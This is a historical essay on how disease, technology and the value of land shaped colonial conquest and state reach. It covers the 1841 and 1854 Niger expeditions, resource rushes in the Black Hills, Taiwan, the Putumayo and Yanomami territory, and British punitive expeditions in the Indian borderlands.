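The British government sent three steamships in 1841 to set up a model farm and encourage trade that might replace the slave trade. Most doctors then believed that bad air caused fever, so the chemist David Boswell Reid designed the ships as giant ventilating systems, as *Science on the Niger* describes. Their chemical filters were meant to purify the air but did not stop mosquitoes.

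The Niger expedition's ships started upriver on 20 August 1841, and the first man fell ill on 3 September. *Medical History of the 1841 Niger expedition*, by the senior surgeon, James McWilliam, records 130 cases of fever among 145 Europeans, and 40 deaths. Curtin gives a death rate of 35 percent, which appears to include accidents and other illnesses. Of the 158 crew members McWilliam classed as black, 11 caught fever and none died of it; all 11 had joined in England. None of the 133 men recruited on the African coast caught it, which fits Curtin's point that resistance came from repeated infection.

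Some of the surgeons had given quinine, a drug made from cinchona bark, but only irregularly. One of them, T. R. H. Thomson, tested it on himself the next year. *William Allen's Narrative of the 1841 Niger expedition* reports that he took six to ten grains a day, spent much time ashore and escaped the dangerous form of the fever. He stopped taking quinine when he got home to Plymouth, and then came down with malaria.

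In 1854 the naval surgeon William Baikie took the steamer *Pleiad* up the Niger and its tributary the Benue. He gave every European about five grains of quinine in wine each morning and again each evening, according to Live Breathe Scotland's *William Balfour Baikie*. The British Society for the History of Medicine (2024) calls this the first clinical trial of preventive quinine, although Baikie had no untreated group for comparison.

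| | 1841 | 1854 |
|---|---|---|
| Ships | Three ventilated steamships | One steamer |
| Europeans | 145 | 12 |
| Other crew | 158 | 54 |
| Start of the voyage upriver | Late August | July |
| Time on the river | 40 to 64 days, depending on the ship | 118 days |
| Preventive quinine | Irregular | About ten grains a day |
| Europeans with fever on the river | 130 | Almost none |
| Europeans who died of river fever | 40 | 0 |

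The figure of 54 comes from The Spectator's *Baikie's Exploring Voyage up the Rivers Kwora and Binue*, an 1856 review of Baikie's book. Gebara's *Relações comerciais e diplomáticas Anglo-africanas durante a expedição ao Níger de 1854* (2016) gives the number of Africans as 43.

Twelve people are a small sample. At the overall 1841 death rate of 28 percent, a group of twelve would all survive about one time in fifty. But one of the three ships, the *Wilberforce*, lost only 7 of its 56 Europeans, and at that rate all twelve would survive about one time in five. Sickness is better evidence than deaths. On the *Wilberforce*, 48 of the 56 caught fever within 45 days, while Baikie's twelve stayed almost entirely healthy for nearly four months.

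The voyages differed in other ways too. Baikie also credited the season and his quick passage through the Niger delta, and at first he thought the season had mattered more than the quinine. The Spectator's reviewer agreed about the season, arguing that the floods had covered the rotting vegetation that was believed to poison the air.

The season is unlikely to explain the difference, because the *Wilberforce* went back up the Niger on a smaller voyage in July 1842, the same month in which Baikie later began his, and seven of the eight Europeans aboard caught fever. Hurrying through the delta would not have helped much either if, as Curtin reports, infected mosquitoes bite at least as often in the savannah beyond it. Quinine is the most likely reason. Baikie had attacks of fever on the way home and for a long time afterwards, so he had probably caught malaria on the river while the drug held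 back the symptoms.

### How much of the improvement came from quinine

Over the following decades, Europeans in West Africa died much less often. In the Royal Navy's West African squadron, the death rate fell from 65 per thousand a year in 1825–45 to 27 in 1858–67. Ashore, army officers had died at a rate of 209 per thousand a year in 1819–36. British officials, who probably lived more like those officers than like enlisted men, died at a rate of 76 on the Gold Coast, now Ghana, and 53 in Lagos in 1881–97.

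Quinine can't account for all of this. The navy's death rate had already dropped to 27 by 1846–48, and the naval doctor Alexander Bryson did not publish the report that persuaded the navy to use quinine routinely until 1847. Meanwhile, doctors on the coast had stopped bleeding fever patients heavily and were giving up calomel, a mercury compound that worsened patients' dehydration. Captains had also learned to anchor well offshore. Curtin thinks the medical reforms of the 1840s together cut European deaths ashore by at least half, and says the effect of quinine can't be separated from the rest.

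Quinine achieved results that the other reforms could not easily have produced. *Monthly Summary*, a digest in an old medical journal, reports that only seven of the squadron's 1,680 men died of fever in 1856, when all took quinine daily. Soldiers and officials living inland could not avoid malaria by staying offshore, as sailors could, so the drug probably mattered more to conquest than the naval figures suggest.

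### Headrick's argument

In *The Tools of Empire* (1981), Daniel Headrick argued that other historians had focused too much on why Europeans wanted colonies and too little on how they were able to take them. He thought that new technology had reduced the money and lives needed to build an empire, until governments and adventurers were willing to try conquests they would once have rejected.

Different inventions made different stages of conquest easier. Steamboats and quinine let Europeans reach the interior, and modern rifles and machine guns let small forces win battles there. Railways, steamship lines and telegraph cables then helped Europeans hold the territory they had taken and profit from it.

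*Imperialism and War Technology*, a summary of an article Headrick published in 1979, describes how quickly weapons changed. Until the 1830s British soldiers used muskets like those carried in 1704. By the end of the century they had the Maxim machine gun and breech-loading rifles, which were much faster to load. African armies usually attacked, often across open ground, and suffered terrible losses. But even troops with the new weapons found guerrillas far harder to beat. The rifle was therefore a greater danger to kingdoms that fielded armies than to people who scattered into hills or forest.

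Steamboats also had limits. The *Pleiad* often ran aground, and it had to stop on the Benue because its crew's tools were too poor to cut enough wood for the engine. Baikie went on in an open boat until about ten canoes of armed men chased him back to the main river. Herbst points out that rapids and shallows interrupt most African rivers. A steamer could therefore carry troops deep into some districts but could not get near others.

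### Porters and the Uganda Railway

Away from navigable rivers, people in tropical Africa carried most goods on their heads. Tsetse flies spread a disease that killed horses and oxen over much of the region, so wagons were rarely practical. Britain built the Uganda Railway between 1896 and 1901 to replace porters on the route from Mombasa, on the coast of what is now Kenya, to Lake Victoria. The line was about 930 kilometres long and cost about £5.5 million.

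A porter who walks 25 kilometres a day needs 37 days to cover that distance, while a slow train averaging 25 kilometres an hour needs 37 hours. One modest train can carry 100 tonnes, as much as 4,000 porters carrying 25 kilograms each. Because a porter needs 74 days to walk there and back, a train that makes the round trip every week does the work of about 42,000 porters.

The railway made transport cheaper only if there was enough freight to carry. Suppose that porters charged £100 to carry a tonne to the lake and a train could do it for £10 once the line was built. These freight rates are invented. At 3 percent, interest on the railway's £5.5 million cost is £165,000 a year, so the railway saves money only if it carries more than about 1,800 tonnes a year. A thinly settled interior that exported little might not supply that much.

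Officials in East Africa had this worry. They encouraged white settlers to farm the highlands partly so that the railway would have freight to carry. They also moved the capital from Mombasa to Nairobi, which had begun as a railway camp. Cheaper access raised the value of the land beside the track, because crops that had been too expensive to carry to the coast were now worth growing. The railway is therefore an imperfect test of the access explanation, since it lowered C and raised V in the same places.

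Britain declared a protectorate over Uganda in 1894, two years before work on the Uganda Railway began. The railway can't have made that claim possible, though it made Uganda much easier to hold.

### Objections to Headrick

The historian William Cohen thought the link between quinine and conquest did not hold for the French empire. In *Malaria and French Imperialism* (1983), he found that the French used surprisingly little quinine even into the twentieth century, and that malaria kept killing them at high rates. In the campaign in the French Sudan, now Mali, the death rate among the French was 280 per thousand, but France still conquered the territory. It also took Madagascar in 1895, although disease killed thousands of its soldiers there.

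The French managed this largely by sending fewer French soldiers. They recruited Africans in the territories they had conquered and used them to conquer the next ones. Fewer Europeans died as their share of the fighting force fell.

Cohen also reverses the usual order of cause and effect, arguing that conquest made the colonies healthier for Europeans because they could then build better housing and communications. The French death rate in Algeria fell from 77 per thousand in 1837–47 to 11 in 1892, but this is weak evidence because medicine changed a great deal over those decades. Tunisia is a better example because the rate there fell from 61 in 1881, the year France invaded, to 12 in 1892, a short time for medical progress to have had such an effect.

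A second objection is that European governments began dividing most of the African interior among themselves only in the 1880s, though Baikie had come home in 1854. Britain did become more active on the coast in the meantime, and in 1861 it made Lagos a colony, ten years after capturing it. But if fever alone had held Europeans back, they would have had little reason to wait another generation before taking the interior.

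Headrick has a reasonable reply to this. If conquest required several inventions, governments had to wait for the last of them, and machine guns reliable enough for a small column came only in the 1880s. But this makes his argument hard to disprove, since one can always credit whichever invention came last. His later book, *Power over Peoples*, puts more weight on failures. According to a review in Connections, he describes steam, medicine and weapons in that book as "necessary but not sufficient" for Western success.

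His reply to Cohen is weaker. African troops in French service carried modern rifles, so new technology still helped them win. They also had so few French officers that a high death rate among the officers could not stop a campaign. But this means quinine was not necessary for conquest, at least for a government that could recruit Africans and accept heavy losses among its own men. Curtin's judgment that medical reform was a "permissive factor" fits the British evidence well but overstates what the French needed.

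The reaction to deaths on the Niger also shows how much depended on willingness. When Laird's private expedition lost 83 percent of its Europeans, the British press took little notice. The 1841 expedition lost a much smaller share, yet Sir Robert Peel's new government ordered it home and barred further official voyages up the river. Curtin says that Peel's ministers were less enthusiastic about humanitarian ventures than their predecessors and used the death rate as an excuse. The deaths were serious, but a more willing government might have continued the voyages.

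### Why cheaper conquest did not bring close government

By 1900 European governments claimed nearly all of tropical Africa, but Herbst's evidence on colonial rule shows that many people in the interior rarely saw an official. If the interior had been ungoverned only because states could not reach it, easier access should have filled it with tax collectors and police.

The gap makes sense if the new technology reduced the cost of conquest much more than the yearly cost of government. Suppose a district yields 100 a year and that, before the new technology, it cost 600 to conquer and 150 a year to hold. Quinine and machine guns might reduce those costs to 60 and 130. A ruler who governs the district closely would still lose 30 a year. He may still send a column to defeat the local army and leave a flag, especially if a rival might claim the district first.

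Railways reduced the cost of holding land only near the track. The land within a day's walk of the Uganda Railway, or 25 kilometres on either side, covered at most 46,500 square kilometres, about 8 percent of the area of present-day Kenya. Beyond that strip, an official who needed supplies still had to hire porters or find other transport, and his costs rose with every day's march.

Colonial governors who wanted to administer the rest often could not afford to. But the British government evidently had the means to govern parts of East Africa more closely, and it preferred to spend the money on a railway to the lake. Britain spent £5.5 million on the line. The interest alone, at the rate assumed above, would have paid 550 district officers £300 a year each.

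The access explanation still explains much. Before the 1840s, disease repeatedly defeated European attempts to trade or settle in West Africa, and African kingdoms that had been safe from European armies lost their independence soon after those armies could reach and defeat them. However, the value explanation better accounts for everyday government. Even after access improved enormously, most poor districts stayed thinly governed because closer rule would still have cost more than it brought in.

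Moral restraint explains very little here. Humanitarians were among the strongest supporters of the 1841 Niger expedition, and the government withdrew it because it was worried about European deaths, not about disturbing the people along the river.

With better rifles, Spain established permanent garrisons in the Cordillera, which it had long wanted to control. Colonial powers had rifles at least as good in much of the African interior, but there they sent a column through and claimed the territory, often decades before they stationed an official there.

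## What happened when something valuable was found

A discovery of gold or rubber is a clearer test than the Uganda Railway, because it can make a place more valuable while the rivers, mountains and boats stay the same. Outsiders should then arrive quickly if states had stayed away because the place was worth too little to them, but should try and fail if states had been unable to reach it.

Four well-documented discoveries allow this comparison, though something else usually changed in the same years. They are well known partly because they ended badly, and a find that nobody followed up would have left few records. These cases therefore show what a discovery can do to a refuge, but not how often it does so.

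### Gold in the Black Hills

The United States fought a war with the Lakota, the western branch of the Sioux, and in 1868 signed a treaty that reserved the Black Hills of western South Dakota for the Sioux as part of a much larger reservation. Under the treaty, any later sale of that land was valid only if three-quarters of the adult Sioux men signed it.

In 1874 an army expedition under George Armstrong Custer reported gold, and prospectors began to enter illegally, according to Teaching American History's *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians*. At first the army enforced the treaty. That September General Philip Sheridan ordered troops to use force against companies of prospectors, though he also said he would support settlement if Congress ended the Sioux's rights.

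The Supreme Court's 1980 judgment, reproduced by FindLaw, describes how the army stopped keeping miners out of the Black Hills. In 1875 a government commission offered to buy the hills for $6 million or rent them for $400,000 a year. The Sioux leaders knew what the gold was worth and wanted at least $70 million. By November President Grant had decided, in confidence, that soldiers should stop resisting the miners, because resistance "only increased their desire and complicated the troubles".

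In December the government ordered Lakota who were hunting outside the reservation to return by the end of January, which the winter made impossible. When the deadline passed, the army attacked them as hostile. The Lakota defeated Custer at the Little Bighorn in June 1876, but those who later surrendered lost their horses and weapons and depended on government food. Congress refused to pay for more food until the Sioux gave up the hills. Only 10 percent of the adult men signed the agreement, but Congress made it law anyway in February 1877, about two and a half years after Custer's report.

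Railways explain little of this. No line entered the hills until the 1880s, and one of the main wagon routes started from Cheyenne, which the railway had reached in 1867, the year before the treaty. Food is a more serious complication, because the bison were disappearing and Congress was already spending more than $1 million a year to feed the Sioux. Congress could now starve them into signing, which would have been harder in 1868. The hills had therefore become easier to take by the time they became more valuable.

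The army's orders still suggest that the hills' value mattered more than the army's ability to reach them. In 1874 soldiers could reach the hills well enough to drive miners out, and they stopped doing so because the president told them to. The courts later valued the hills at $17.1 million as of 1877, nearly three times what the commission had offered. They awarded interest at 5 percent a year, which comes to about $88 million by 1980. The Sioux have refused the money and still want the land.

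### Camphor in highland Taiwan

Taiwan's Qing rulers had long kept Chinese settlers out of the island's mountain forests, where camphor trees grew. Druggists had long used camphor, a crystal distilled from the wood, and from about 1870 manufacturers also needed it for celluloid, an early plastic. In the 1880s Qing armies attacked the mountain peoples in the camphor districts but never gained firm control.

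Japan took Taiwan from China in 1895. *From Wet Diplomacy to Scorched Earth*, a history of the frontier, explains that merchants and officials had previously relied on personal ties with the mountain peoples, which they had to keep renewing because no courts or police could enforce an agreement. The Japanese replaced these ties with a guard line, a strip of burned ground with armed bunkers and guard posts that enclosed Indigenous settlements in the north. From 1903 to 1915 they lengthened the line and then moved it inward.

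The line also worked as a blockade. When one group of the Atayal people kept attacking the guards, the Japanese cut off its supplies and bombed its fields at harvest time, according to the Taipei Times (2021). The group gave up its guns in November 1908, with winter coming. In 1910 the governor-general, Sakuma Samata, began a five-year plan to subdue the remaining peoples, and in 1914 his forces attacked the Truku, in the mountains above the east coast. The historian Toulouse-Antonin Roy, whose thesis the Taipei Times (2023) quotes, counts hundreds of campaigns between 1895 and 1915. Japanese forces shelled and burned villages and moved tens of thousands of people from their homes.

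The effect of camphor in Taiwan is harder to isolate than the effect of the valuable finds in the other three cases, because Japan took over the island with better artillery and far more money than the Qing just as camphor was becoming important to industry. Camphor alone therefore can't explain why the conquest succeeded, but it helps explain who was attacked and when. The Qing had already attacked the camphor districts with a weaker army. The Japanese built their guard line in the north, where much of the camphor was, and left parts of the southern mountains until later. The same army faced both regions, so camphor may explain this order, but officials also thought the southern peoples were less hostile.

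The conquest took about twenty years, compared with two and a half in the Black Hills. Camphor gave both governments a reason to invade, but steep forest and determined defenders slowed them greatly.

### Rubber on the Putumayo

The Putumayo flows from the Colombian Andes to the Amazon through forest that Peru and Colombia both claimed. C. Reginald Enock, who edited Hardenburg's *The Putumayo, the Devil's Paradise* (1912), wrote in its introduction that outsiders knew almost nothing of the region until the 1890s. Demand for rubber tyres then brought traders up the river. The largest business belonged to a Peruvian, Julio César Arana, who later registered it in London as the Peruvian Amazon Company.

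Wild rubber trees grew scattered through the forest, so the traders needed people who could find them and carry the rubber out. They forced the Huitoto, the Bora and their neighbours to do it. *Roger Casement and the Putumayo Atrocities* (Farje, 2003) defines a *correría* as a raid to capture workers, a *fabrico* as a collecting season of 75 days, and a *muchacho* as a young Indian whom the company hired to supervise the enslaved. The company's agents tortured and killed people who brought in too little rubber.

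According to Enock, the region's population fell from 40,000 or 50,000 to less than 10,000. This loss of at least three-quarters includes people who fled to more remote districts, and the earlier figure must have been a guess.

An intruder's need for local labour may protect the inhabitants very little, because the person managing the workers may not stay long enough to benefit from keeping them alive. As an invented example, suppose a collector could deliver 100 kilograms of rubber a season for twenty seasons, or 200 kilograms a season for four seasons before he died or ran away. An owner who planned to stay for all twenty seasons would get 2,000 kilograms from the first arrangement and 800 from the second. But an agent on commission who expected to leave after three seasons would be paid for 300 kilograms under the first and 600 under the second. He would have even less reason to spare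 the workers if he could replace the dead by raiding another village.

Peru's government in Lima was thirty to forty days' travel from Iquitos, the Peruvian port on the Amazon, and the easiest route was by sea through Panama and then New York or Southampton. The rubber traders' steamers took another two weeks from Iquitos to the Putumayo. Enock partly excuses the government because of this isolation. But it could not plead ignorance, because an official Peruvian publication had carried a government engineer's protest, dated 1905, that traders in the forest were hunting Indians and selling them. Officials in Iquitos could also have reached the Putumayo by the rivers used to ship the rubber. Britain sent its consul Roger Casement to investigate in 1910, and his report confirmed the atrocities.

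Steam launches carried the rubber, but steamers had worked on the Amazon since 1853, and there was no comparable invasion of the Putumayo for about forty years, until rubber made the voyage worthwhile. The delay suggests that the value of rubber did more than easier access to open the region, although a company moved in to exploit it while the government stayed away.

### Gold in Yanomami territory

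The Yanomami live in the forest on both sides of the border between Brazil and Venezuela. Their territory in Brazil is about the size of Portugal, and outsiders can reach parts of it only by air. Survival International's *Cronologia pueblo yanomami* (2019) records that Brazil's military government began building a road into the territory in 1973, that the workers brought diseases which almost wiped out two communities, and that the government abandoned the road in 1976. The first tin miners arrived in 1975.

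News of the minerals spread in the 1980s. Survival International's *Yanomami timeline* (2019) estimates that 40,000 gold miners worked in Yanomami territory between 1987 and 1990. Even in 2006, Brazil's health service counted fewer than 16,000 Indigenous people there. Cultural Survival reports that more than 15 percent of the Yanomami in Brazil died during the rush, mostly from malaria and other diseases, malnutrition and violence. Minority Rights Group puts the figure at 20 percent. In 1990 the government decided to expel the miners, and in 1992, after an international campaign, it recognised the territory. Miners killed 16 people at the village of Haximú the next year.

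The road can't explain the rush, since the government had abandoned it ten years earlier. Air access is harder to rule out, because the army built its first base in the territory in 1985 and miners could have used its runways. But small planes were not new, and the miners cleared many airstrips of their own once they had gold to pay for them.

The later invasions come closer to testing what the state was willing to do, because everyone already knew about the gold. In 2018 soldiers removed more than 1,500 miners from one river. The Instituto Socioambiental (2019), a Brazilian organisation that works on Indigenous rights, reported that the army then closed its bases on the two main routes in, and that mining surged in January 2019. President Jair Bolsonaro, who took office that month, favoured mining in the Amazon. His successor, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, sent in the armed forces in February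 2023.

MAAP's *Illegal gold mining in Yanomami Indigenous Territory (northern Brazilian Amazon)* (2026) measures the results from satellite images.

| Year | Newly mined land, in hectares | Government action |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Just over 1,000 | Pro-mining policy |
| 2022 | Nearly 1,800 | Pro-mining policy |
| 2023 | 330 | Large expulsion from February |
| 2024 | 84 | Permanent command centre opens |
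| 2025 | 45 | Operations continue |

The expulsion was less final than these figures suggest. The Star's *Brazil says it has nearly cleared gold miners from Amazon Yanomami reservation* (2024) reports that the armed forces removed 80 percent of some 25,000 miners, but that miners began to return once the troops withdrew. The Brazilian government (2025) counted 4,570 hectares of active mining in March 2024 and 269 in February 2025. MAAP's table covers only newly affected land, so it would miss miners who went back to old pits, as many of those who returned probably did.

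The damage has lasted longer than the rush. Mongabay's *Illegal miners adapt their strategies in Yanomami Amazon territory* (2026) reports 117 Yanomami deaths from malnutrition in 2019–2022, more than four times as many as in the previous four years. Guns the miners brought remain in the territory, and *Garimpo inunda terra Yanomami com armas e causa mortes* (Borges, 2026) reports that 30 Yanomami with gunshot wounds reached the state's main hospital between January and August 2026. The Moxihatëtëma, an isolated group of 75 to 100 people, also live in the territory. Miners have worked nearby, and malaria could reach the group without anyone making contact.

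After the first round of the presidential election in October 2026, Yanomami associations reported that miners were dividing up plots because they expected Flávio Bolsonaro, the former president's son, to win. Miners had also phoned villages to say they were coming back and offered young people money to clear airstrips, according to Borges (2026), in *Yanomami denunciam invasões de garimpeiros perto do 2º turno*. The gold and the forest had not changed since September, so if the associations are right, the miners were responding to what they thought the next government would allow.

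PBS News' *Incumbent Lula is declared winner of Brazil's election as Bolsonaro rejects results* (2026) reports that Lula won the second round, but Bolsonaro refused to concede and asked for the result to be annulled. Brasil de Fato's *Ações federais retiram 10 aeronaves e 15 pistas do garimpo* (2026) counts 1,391 enforcement actions in the territory between July and October.

### Why private intruders come where states do not

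The state led the invasion only in Taiwan. Prospectors came first in the Black Hills, traders on the Putumayo and miners in Yanomami territory. Because they counted fewer costs, they could profit from places that a government had no interest in ruling. When a government compares V with C, it has to include years of policing and administration. A miner compares the gold he expects to find only with his fares, food and fuel, because he doesn't pay for governing the place or for the malaria he leaves behind.

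A government can keep a gold miner out by raising his costs, even if it never catches him. In June 2026 a gram of gold sold for about 750 reais in Boa Vista, the nearest large city. That bought 97 litres of diesel there but only 11 inside Yanomami territory, where sellers had to evade the patrols. A return flight cost a miner 20 grams of gold before he had dug any. Some miners still went, but in small groups that hid deep in the forest. Officials told Mongabay they now had to walk up to 100 kilometres to find them.

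Private intruders may be well funded and organised. A specialist quoted in PBS News' *Brazil gold mining rush brings deforestation and mercury risks to the Amazon* says that Brazil's largest criminal organisations finance illegal gold mining and can pay for dredges costing up to 15 million reais. Borges (2026), in *Mineradora vira ré na Justiça por garimpo de cassiterita em RR*, reports that a federal court agreed in August 2026 to try a large tin producer that prosecutors accuse of belonging to a criminal organisation mining Yanomami land.

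Governments responded differently to these intruders. The United States stopped the prospectors, then let them in, and finally fought a war that gave them the land. Peru did little while a company destroyed most of a population. Brazil has alternated between expelling miners and tolerating them. In all three countries, the inhabitants' safety depended on whether the government would spend money and political support on keeping its own citizens out. A refuge without officials is protected from taxes and conscription, but it is also exposed to anyone else who can afford the journey.

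### What threatens uncontacted peoples now

Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025), the most complete recent evidence on such threats, counts at least 196 peoples or groups in ten countries who avoid contact with outsiders. About 95 percent are in the Amazon, and 124 are in Brazil. The Associated Press, in PBS News' *Without stronger protections, uncontacted Indigenous groups could vanish within a decade* (2025), describes the survey as an attempt at one of the broadest tallies yet.

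Survival International finds that resource extraction threatens 96 percent of uncontacted groups. Logging threatens nearly 65 percent, mining more than 40 percent and agribusiness more than 20 percent. Drug traffickers threaten more than 30 percent, and missionaries are trying to reach more than one in six. Government infrastructure projects directly threaten at least 38 groups. Most of the pressure therefore comes from people who want timber, minerals, farmland or smuggling routes, and few of them want to govern the inhabitants.

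Survival International has campaigned for Indigenous peoples since 1969, and it published the survey as part of that work. Its warning that almost half the groups could be wiped out within ten years if current threats continue is a judgement, and a campaigning organisation has reason to choose alarming assumptions. Its count is less open to that objection, but the share under threat may still be too high. Survival International itself notes that pressure on their land makes uncontacted peoples more likely to be documented, so a group that no logger or miner has approached is more likely to be missing from the list.

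Even allowing for that bias, the survey is hard to reconcile with the idea that remoteness keeps people safe. The groups it lists live in some of the least accessible forest in the world, yet outsiders want something from nearly all of that forest.

### Valuable land that outsiders did not take

Neglect did not protect any of the four peoples for long once outsiders thought their land was valuable. But some peoples have kept valuable land because they had other protection. The Igorots kept Spain from holding their gold mines for most of three centuries, as the access explanation predicts.

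Yanomami territory has been a different kind of exception since 2023. The area of newly mined land kept falling even as gold prices rose to record highs, because the government made mining there so expensive and dangerous. Some of the mining may have moved elsewhere. PBS News reports that it intensified on other Indigenous lands, especially that of the Kayapó, where miners have cleared about 7,940 hectares. Enforcement can protect a valuable refuge, but concentrating it in one territory may leave another more exposed.

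About 500 uncontacted Hongana Manyawa live in forest above nickel deposits on the Indonesian island of Halmahera. Survival International writes that mining companies have known about them for at least a dozen years and that the campaign it began in 2023 has disrupted the mining plans. One major partner has withdrawn, and some potential buyers of the nickel have spoken in support of uncontacted peoples. Survival International has an interest in showing that its campaigns work, and companies are still mining in the forest. But the withdrawal suggests that buyers and investors far from a refuge can make its minerals less valuable to a mining company.

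## Whether poor peoples who raided were left alone

Gold, rubber and camphor drew outsiders into refuges, but peoples who had none of them could still be attacked. The Black Mountain stood on the edge of British India's North-West Frontier, in what is now Pakistan. Rand's *‘From the Black Mountain to Waziristan’* reports that British officials regarded the Pashtun peoples who lived there as impoverished and largely insignificant. Britain still sent five expeditions against them between 1852 and 1892, including one in 1888 with nearly 10,000 troops. Some of these people had attacked police posts and killed officials, and the government cared more about stopping these attacks than about any tax they could pay.

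British troops carried out more than 60 expeditions on the North-West Frontier between 1849, when Britain annexed the Punjab, and 1914. In most of these, the troops marched in, did what damage they could and left.

### How a punitive expedition worked

In 1865 the secretary to the Punjab government wrote that sending an expedition into the hills was "always in the nature of a judicial act". Condos and Rand's *Coercion and Conciliation at the Edge of Empire* describes what this meant for the Mahsuds, a Pashtun people in the mountains of Waziristan.

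In 1860 about 3,000 Mahsuds attacked Tank, a town in British territory, and lost their leader in the attempt. The government sent General Neville Chamberlain after them with more than 5,000 troops and 1,600 irregulars. The Mahsuds did not resist his advance, so he destroyed the dead leader's forts and houses but spared the property of a chief who had taken no part in the raid. After the Mahsuds attacked his camp at night, killing 63 of his men and wounding 166, he decided to punish the whole people.

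When some Mahsud chiefs came to negotiate, the British told them either to pay a large fine and hand over hostages or to let the army march through their country unopposed. The chiefs refused both. Chamberlain marched to the town of Kaniguram, whose people paid a fine to save it, and destroyed the neighbouring town of Makin. On the way home his troops burned what they had spared on the way in. They began paying for their fodder again once they had left Mahsud land.

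Chamberlain withdrew without securing the Mahsuds' submission. They came to terms only in 1861, after a long and costly blockade had shut them out of British markets.

The British burned crops and houses because, like the armies that hunted Maroons, they could seldom catch the inhabitants. Richard Temple, a Punjab official, argued in 1856 that hillmen took everything they could carry and left only walls, roofs and crops, so troops who spared those would achieve nothing. He added that every man in such a village was guilty, which meant the troops did not have to identify the raiders.

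A 2017 article on such expeditions, *Swift Injustice*, calls this kind of violence "spectacular, exemplary and tutelary". The British wanted other peoples to see and learn from it. Officers spoke of "lifting the purdah", or veil, by which they meant showing that no valley was beyond their reach. In 1888 a British column entered Thakot, a village near the Black Mountain, for the first time. The troops marched through behind bagpipes playing "You're o'er lang in coming, lads" and left the village standing.

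The Mahsud expeditions rarely achieved what the government had demanded.

| Expedition | Trigger | What the troops did | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1860 | Attack on Tank | Burned villages and crops | None until a blockade forced terms in 1861 |
| 1881 | Second attack on Tank, in 1879 | Marched through the hills for a month, seizing food and making maps | Four months later, several wanted men and 80 hostages |
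| 1894–95 | Attack on a party marking the Afghan border, which killed 45 | Destroyed towers and villages, seized grain and animals | Surrender of the wanted men and payment of 12,828 rupees in fines |

In 1895 the British also added more than 10,000 rupees to the yearly allowance they paid the Mahsuds for good behaviour. The increase alone would cover the fines in less than sixteen months. The Mahsuds killed only four soldiers during that expedition, according to Rand, but 171 died of pneumonia.

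### The Tirah campaign of 1897 and 1898

The largest of these wars began in August 1897, when Afridi fighters captured the posts in the Khyber Pass, the main road between India and Afghanistan, during a general rising along the frontier. The British had paid the Afridis a subsidy for sixteen years to guard the pass, and the regiment stationed there consisted entirely of Afridis. The Afridis' Orakzai neighbours joined the war.

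The government sent General William Lockhart into Tirah, the Afridis' and Orakzais' mountain country, with nearly 35,000 troops and 20,000 camp followers. The two peoples could field an estimated 40,000 to 50,000 men. Lockhart's troops stormed the heights at Dargai in October, then occupied the main valleys, where they burned houses and took grain. They left in December, before the worst of the winter, while Afridi marksmen fired on them from the hills. The campaign killed or wounded more than 1,000 of Lockhart's force.

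By April 1898 the Afridis had submitted and agreed to give up rifles and pay a fine. Britain didn't annex Tirah, and later resumed paying Afridis to guard the Khyber. No tax on Tirah could have covered the cost of an army that size. The government was fighting for the pass and its reputation along the whole frontier.

### The close border and the forward policy

British officials argued for decades about whether to keep doing this. The National Army Museum describes the "close border" policy as having as little to do with the hill peoples as possible and sending an expedition when they gave offence. The Punjab government favoured it, and it mostly prevailed for the first thirty years of British rule there. Supporters of a "forward" policy wanted to intervene more actively in the hills, partly because they feared a Russian advance through Afghanistan. Close-border officials replied that the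 British could wait on the Indus, well supplied, and leave a Russian army to struggle with the mountains and the tribes.

The two sides disagreed largely about cost. Lord Dalhousie, the governor-general, had argued in 1851 for staying out of the Naga Hills, at the other end of India. He wanted to trade with the Nagas while they were peaceful and shut them out of British markets when they were not. This would work "far better, at less cost, and with more justice" than annexing them, he wrote in a minute preserved in The Naga Database's *extracts on Nagas from 'Assam Administration Report'*. British troops withdrew that March, and Nagas carried out 22 raids in the same year, killing 55 people and capturing 113. Some of the raids might have happened anyway, but Dalhousie had not accounted for the harm raids did to the people living below the hills.

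Winston Churchill wrote in *Coalition with Primitives, 1897 / The Riddle of the Frontier*, an extract from his 1898 book, that the line of the mountains had not been enough of a deterrent, so the government had added punitive expeditions, which critics called "Butcher and Bolt". General John Adye complained in *Indian Frontier Policy* that the wars and expeditions on the frontier had been costly and sometimes unjust, and had not strengthened Britain's position.

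Whether it was cheaper to punish or to govern depended on how long each expedition kept the peace. Write E for the cost of an expedition and n for the years of quiet that follow it. As before, h is the yearly cost of holding a place and v its yearly yield. Leaving aside the damage done by raids, repeated expeditions are cheaper than government if

E / n < h − v.

Suppose an expedition against the Mahsuds cost 600 and governing them would lose 50 a year. Expeditions would then be cheaper than governing if they came more than twelve years apart. The expeditions of 1860, 1881 and 1894 came 21 and 13 years apart, so on these invented figures the close-border officials were right, though only narrowly by 1894. British troops were burning Mahsud villages again in 1901, only seven years later, when the forward party would have had the better argument.

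But British advances could also shorten the peace. The Mahsuds attacked in 1894 because a British party had come to mark a border through the hills. Rand concludes that resistance to British expansion set off more expeditions than unprovoked raiding did. If so, officials who cited the frequent expeditions as a reason to advance were partly citing the results of earlier advances.

The two policies also differed less in practice than in debate. Lord Curzon, viceroy from 1899 to 1905, wanted to cut military spending and officially sent no punitive expeditions to the frontier, compared with thirteen in the 1890s. Condos and Rand point out that his government blockaded the Mahsuds from December 1900 and then reinforced the blockade with raids on their villages. The commissioner in charge reported that this caused more suffering than any earlier operation.

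The dispute continued after Curzon. *A Costly Policy*, a newspaper article from 1937, credits a "half forward" policy with a very large fall in raiding. It also describes the considerable subsidies that kept the peace, and predicts a serious upheaval every ten years or so under any policy.

### The Lushai Hills, from punishment to annexation

In the Lushai Hills, now the Indian state of Mizoram, the same government first punished the raiders, then annexed the country twenty years later. According to Sen's *Insurgent law* (2022), tea planters had been encroaching on Lushai land, and the Lushais raided their tea gardens. In one attack they carried off Mary Winchester, a planter's six-year-old daughter.

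John Edgar, the official in charge of the neighbouring district of Cachar, compared three responses to the raids in 1871. He thought guarding the whole edge of the forest would be the most expensive. Many guards would die in the rainy season, and in very unhealthy years they might have to withdraw altogether. Annexation might pay for its own internal administration, because the hills were rich in rubber, but the government would then have to defend the Lushais against peoples further east, who were said to be fiercer and about whom it knew almost nothing. Edgar therefore recommended friendly trade and a well-planned expedition against the chiefs known to have raided.

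Two columns entered the hills in December 1871. The one from Cachar had 1,500 infantry, 2,240 carriers and 121 elephants. By late February the troops had recovered Mary Winchester, and the chiefs had submitted and agreed to return captured guns and let officials visit their villages. FIBIS's *Lushai Expedition* lists their fine, which included two elephant tusks, a set of war gongs and a necklace. The fine can't have covered more than a tiny part of the expedition's cost.

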